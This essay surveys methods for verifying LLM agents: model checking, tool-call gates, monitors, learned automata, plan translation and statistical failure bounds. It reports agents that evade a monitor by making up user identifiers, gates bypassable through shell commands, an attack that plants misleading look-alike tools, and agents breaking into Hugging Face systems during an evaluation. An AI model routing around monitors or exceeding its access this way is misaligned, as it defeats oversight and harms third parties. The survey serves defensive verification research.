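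In one task, an agent has to cross a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. It moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The prompt describes the grid, lists the holes and gives the agent's current square, but omits earlier moves. The other tasks are to drive a taxi without running out of fuel and to trade shares without going bankrupt.

The next table gives the probability of the bad outcome, the number of states and the total time for five small open models. The last row is for a neural network trained for each task by reinforcement learning.

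| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | 0.98 (17 states, 4 h 15 min) | Unfinished after 5 h |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 11 min) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (94 states, 2 min) |
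| Mistral 7B | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
| Trained network | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0.18 (14 states, under 1 s) | 0 (130 states, under 1 s) |

Gross and colleagues conclude that the language models generally did worse than the trained networks. Three of the five language models were certain to run out of fuel, even though the prompt gave the petrol station's location. Running the language models took nearly all the checking time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on the lake (own calculation).

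Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading. The agent reached only four squares, and with this layout of holes, the only safe way to do that is to answer "up" every time. It then slides back and forth along the top row forever, without falling in or reaching the goal.

A stronger property would catch this. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, uses the operator U, for "until", in properties such as

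P≥0.99 (¬collision U goal)

This requires the agent to reach its goal without colliding on the way, with probability at least 0.99. An agent that avoids collisions by never arriving would fail.

Gross also has the language model write the weights of a small neural network once, and the network then chooses the agent's actions. Storm checks the network, so nobody needs to enumerate what the language model might do. With two much newer models and three tasks, all 18 runs produced a network with the highest possible probability of success. In a separate test with a fuel-reserve rule, correcting one network against a list of optimal actions raised its accuracy to 98.4% but made it break the rule. The model checker detected the violation, and the language model repaired the network after one round of feedback. This is a promising way to get a verified policy from an unverified language model,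 but it needs a complete model of the task, and the networks have no memory either.

### Why the memory matters most

The 2025 method removes all four sources of branching. Fixed random seeds make the language model give the same answer to the same prompt, the agent can choose only from a short list of actions, the PRISM model lists every outcome, and each prompt contains only the current state.

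Most of these could be restored without making the state space much larger. If the tool could read the probabilities of the model's possible answers, for example, the frozen lake would still have at most 17 states, but with more transitions between them. Gross and colleagues couldn't do this because the software that ran their models didn't provide those probabilities.

If the model instead sees every square it has visited, the number of possible inputs grows with each decision. Each move can end in up to three places, so in its first 20 decisions the model could face as many as 1.7 billion histories. At one answer a second, roughly Llama's speed in the table, collecting all the answers would take about 55 years (own calculation). The agent can also move around the ice indefinitely, so the number of histories is infinite unless the length of a run is limited.

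A deployed agent almost always needs this memory. For example, an agent that debugs a program has to know which fixes it has already tried. Developers could add such facts to the task's state, but they would have to decide in advance which facts matter.

### Keeping only the facts that matter

Dantas and colleagues describe a model of a tool-using agent in which each state consists of the task's status, the agent's memory and its tool-call history. Labels mark facts relevant to safety, such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". The tool-call history still grows at every step, so this representation doesn't shrink the state space by itself. It helps only if the designer can replace the history with the few facts that the property being checked depends on.

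Suppose the property is that an agent never sends an email outside the company after reading a confidential file, unless a person has approved it. Checking this requires tracking only whether the agent has read such a file and whether it has approval, which gives four states. A short piece of ordinary code, called a gate, intercepts every tool call and blocks outside emails if the agent has read a confidential file and has no approval.

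To check this system, we can assume that the language model may choose any action at any time. With ten actions and three outcomes each, the checker examines at most 120 transitions (own calculation). If none of them breaks the rule, the rule holds for all 3.5 × 10^29 trajectories of 20 steps and for longer ones too. The proof is sound because the assumption gives an over-approximation, which includes every trajectory the real system can produce.

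Several recent projects leave the inside of the language model out of the proof. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentVerify puts the model inside a finite-state machine as an unpredictable component. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) combines the model's answers, human decisions, clock times and the order in which agents act into one external sequence. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) assumes only that the surrounding program can intercept every tool call before it takes effect.

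That assumption matters because an agent that can also run shell commands might send the file without using the email tool. The gate may also miss a confidential file that nobody labelled. The proof therefore depends on conventional software and on people's labels, though engineers can inspect and test these more easily than a language model.

The approach also can't show that the agent does anything useful, because a model that is free to choose any action may do nothing forever. *Lean4Agent* (2026) addresses this by assuming that the language model can produce the required result of a step whenever the conditions for that step hold. It can then verify that each step supplies what later steps need. This catches badly designed workflows but doesn't check whether the model can actually produce those results.

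When a monitor blocks an agent's unsafe actions, the agent may complete few of its tasks. Dantas and colleagues studied two open-weight models on tasks involving customer transactions. A monitor intercepted up to 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents often tried another, for example by making up user identifiers. Nobody has replicated these figures, so they may not apply to other agents, but they show why proving that a monitor works doesn't prove that the agent will complete its task.

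Checking is easier when a developer fixes the order of the steps in advance in a workflow graph. AgentProof, another system in the survey, checks graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule that required human approval. But most deployed agents choose their next step as they run, so there is no complete graph to check before they start.

### Learning the model from past runs

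A free model includes many actions that the agent would probably never take. Developers can make the abstraction more realistic by recording the agent's past runs and allowing only the behavior that appears in them. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small finite-state machines this way, with transitions based on which step directly follows which. It uses them to predict an agent's next step and to stop runs that are likely to fail.

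Suppose the recorded runs are "log in, read, log out" and "log in, read, search, read, log out". The machine then has transitions from "read" to "search" and back. It therefore allows an agent to repeat these two steps forever, which no recorded run does. It doesn't allow "delete" after "read", although the agent may be able to do that.

A proof about this machine shows that nothing bad happens as long as the agent stays within the machine's transitions. It doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because the machine isn't an over-approximation and may leave out things the agent can do. For example, if a dangerous step occurs in one run out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 recorded runs don't contain it (own calculation).

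Learned models may still make good warning systems. ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues review, learns a Markov chain from past runs and estimates the probability that the current run will become unsafe. In simulated household tasks, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% of the tasks. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead, without false alarms. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the driving result as very uncertain because it comes from a single study.

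### The plan and its translation

Another approach is to have the agent write out its whole plan first, then translate the plan into a formal model and check the model. This leaves only one trajectory to examine, so the number of states is small, but the translation is the weak point.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., 2025) tested model checking of plans on a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems with known answers. A language model read each problem and plan and wrote a program for the model checker NuSMV. The program had a yes/no variable for each fact, conditions and effects for each action, and a counter that kept the actions in order. NuSMV checked the property F goal, which means that the plan eventually reaches its goal. The researchers also asked the same language models to judge the plans directly.

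| Model and method | Correct verdicts, where it gave one | No verdict | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with model checking | 52.06% | 34.61% | 15.8 s |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 80.37% | 0% | 7.9 s |
| GPT-5, with model checking | 95.89% | 6.87% | 47.1 s |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 99.59% | 0% | 15.3 s |

Both language models did better without the model checker. If we count missing verdicts as failures, GPT-5 was right about 89% of the time with formal checking (own calculation) and 99.59% of the time without it. NuSMV can easily handle models this small, so it probably wasn't the problem. The language models sometimes wrote programs that NuSMV couldn't read, or that described something other than the plan. Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's formal model passed the check but didn't fully reflect what the plan was meant to do.

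These errors can be hard to notice. Suppose an agent plans to back up a folder and then delete it, and the translation states that the backup action always succeeds. The checker will correctly prove that a backup exists before the deletion. But if the disk is full, the real backup tool may fail and the agent may delete the only copy. The agent may also depart from its plan, and then even a perfect translation of the plan won't describe what the agent did.

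Ramani and colleagues argue that the formal version is still valuable because a direct judgement comes with no guarantee. This is a fair point if someone reviews the formal model, since its assumptions are explicit. Without a review, the guarantee covers only what the translator wrote.

Planetarium, a benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, also suggests that correct translation is difficult. Models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning, so a checker that tested only syntax would have accepted most of the wrong ones. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old, and GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4o in the other test suggests that newer ones would do better.

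### What 3,000 successful runs establish

Statistical testing doesn't require a formal model of the agent. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if 3,000 runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, if n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

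This formula doesn't include the number of possible trajectories, so an agent with 10^29 trajectories needs no more tests than one with a hundred. Testing therefore remains possible even when there are too many trajectories to enumerate.

If some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which works for any number of failures. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16% (own calculation). *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses this method to bound the failure rates of individual tools, such as one that removes personal data from a text. It then combines these bounds into one for the agent.

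Very low failure rates take many runs to establish. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. At five minutes each, these would take more than 28 years one after another, although many could run at once. A failure limit of 0.1% may also be too weak for a popular product, since an agent that performs a million tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times a day (own calculations).

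*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects that the steps of an agent's run aren't independent, because each one depends on what came before, so testers can't treat 3,000 steps as 3,000 tests. They can instead count each whole run as one test, resetting the agent and its environment between runs. This no longer works if the agent carries memory from one run to the next. The paper is also right that testers must estimate the failure rates again whenever the underlying model changes.

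The more serious limitation is that the result covers only the distribution of tasks the testers sampled. If the 3,000 runs used ordinary emails, they don't bound the failure rate for emails designed to manipulate the agent. An attacker who finds one message that works can send it every time, and the failure rate may then be close to 100%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* explicitly assumes that an attacker can't influence the inputs to some of its components.

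*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) includes misleading inputs in the test distribution. The agents it studies choose from 300 tools. A search program picks the ten tools whose descriptions best match the user's request, and a language model chooses one of them. In each of a trial's ten rounds, another language model adds five tools that look plausible but don't do the job. Some have labels such as "[official]" or "v2", and others nearly copy the name of a real tool. The new tools depend on what the agent chose in the previous round. A trial succeeds only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round.

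After 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues put the 95% confidence upper bound on the success rate at about 20% for both the misleading labels and the near-copies. The near-copies pushed the correct tool off the list of ten in 89% of trials. Even when they forced the search program to include a suitable tool, the upper bound stayed below 50%. The language models were fairly small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

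The 20% also understates how often the agent chose correctly in individual rounds, because one mistake fails a whole trial. An agent with an independent 85% chance of choosing correctly in each round would get through all ten rounds only about 20% of the time (own calculation). Counting this way is still right for an action that nobody can undo.

Bad results like these remain relevant against a stronger attacker, because any attacker who can add the same tools can copy the researchers' method. The agent's success rate against the best attack therefore can't be higher than it was in the test. But a good result, such as a 99.9% success rate against one attack, doesn't show how the agent would do against a better one.

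### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that testing is not enough for powerful AI systems. It proposes combining a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

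Such a proof is attractive because it could cover situations nobody has tested, including attacks. If the world model allows an email to contain any text, a proof about the gate in the earlier example covers every manipulative email anyone could write.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof about a model gives no strong guarantee about the physical world, because the model is only an approximation. The threats that worry people most involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use it. He also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

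A world model doesn't have to be exact. Where nobody knows what will happen, the model can allow a wide range of outcomes, and a proof that covers the whole range is still valid. The AJPF checks did this by allowing every combination of the listed perceptions. But the wider the range, the less one can prove. If any email in the model might cause any reaction from its reader, a proof can't rule out much harm unless the agent sends no emails.

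Even a strong proof is of limited value if the world model might be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall probability of harm could then be slightly above 1% (own calculation). Tightening the proved bound to one in a billion would hardly change this figure, whereas a better world model would reduce it.

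I think Dickson's objection is strongest for claims about physical or social harm and weaker for claims about software. Engineers can describe exactly what a gate does with each tool call, and they can often describe a database fairly well. But they may be wrong about where the software's environment ends. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

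The 2026 work on gates and agent skills has a more modest goal than Dalrymple and colleagues do. It aims to prove which tool calls can get through, and largely leaves open what happens in the world afterwards. This makes the proofs much more practical, but an agent with permission to send email can still send false statements.
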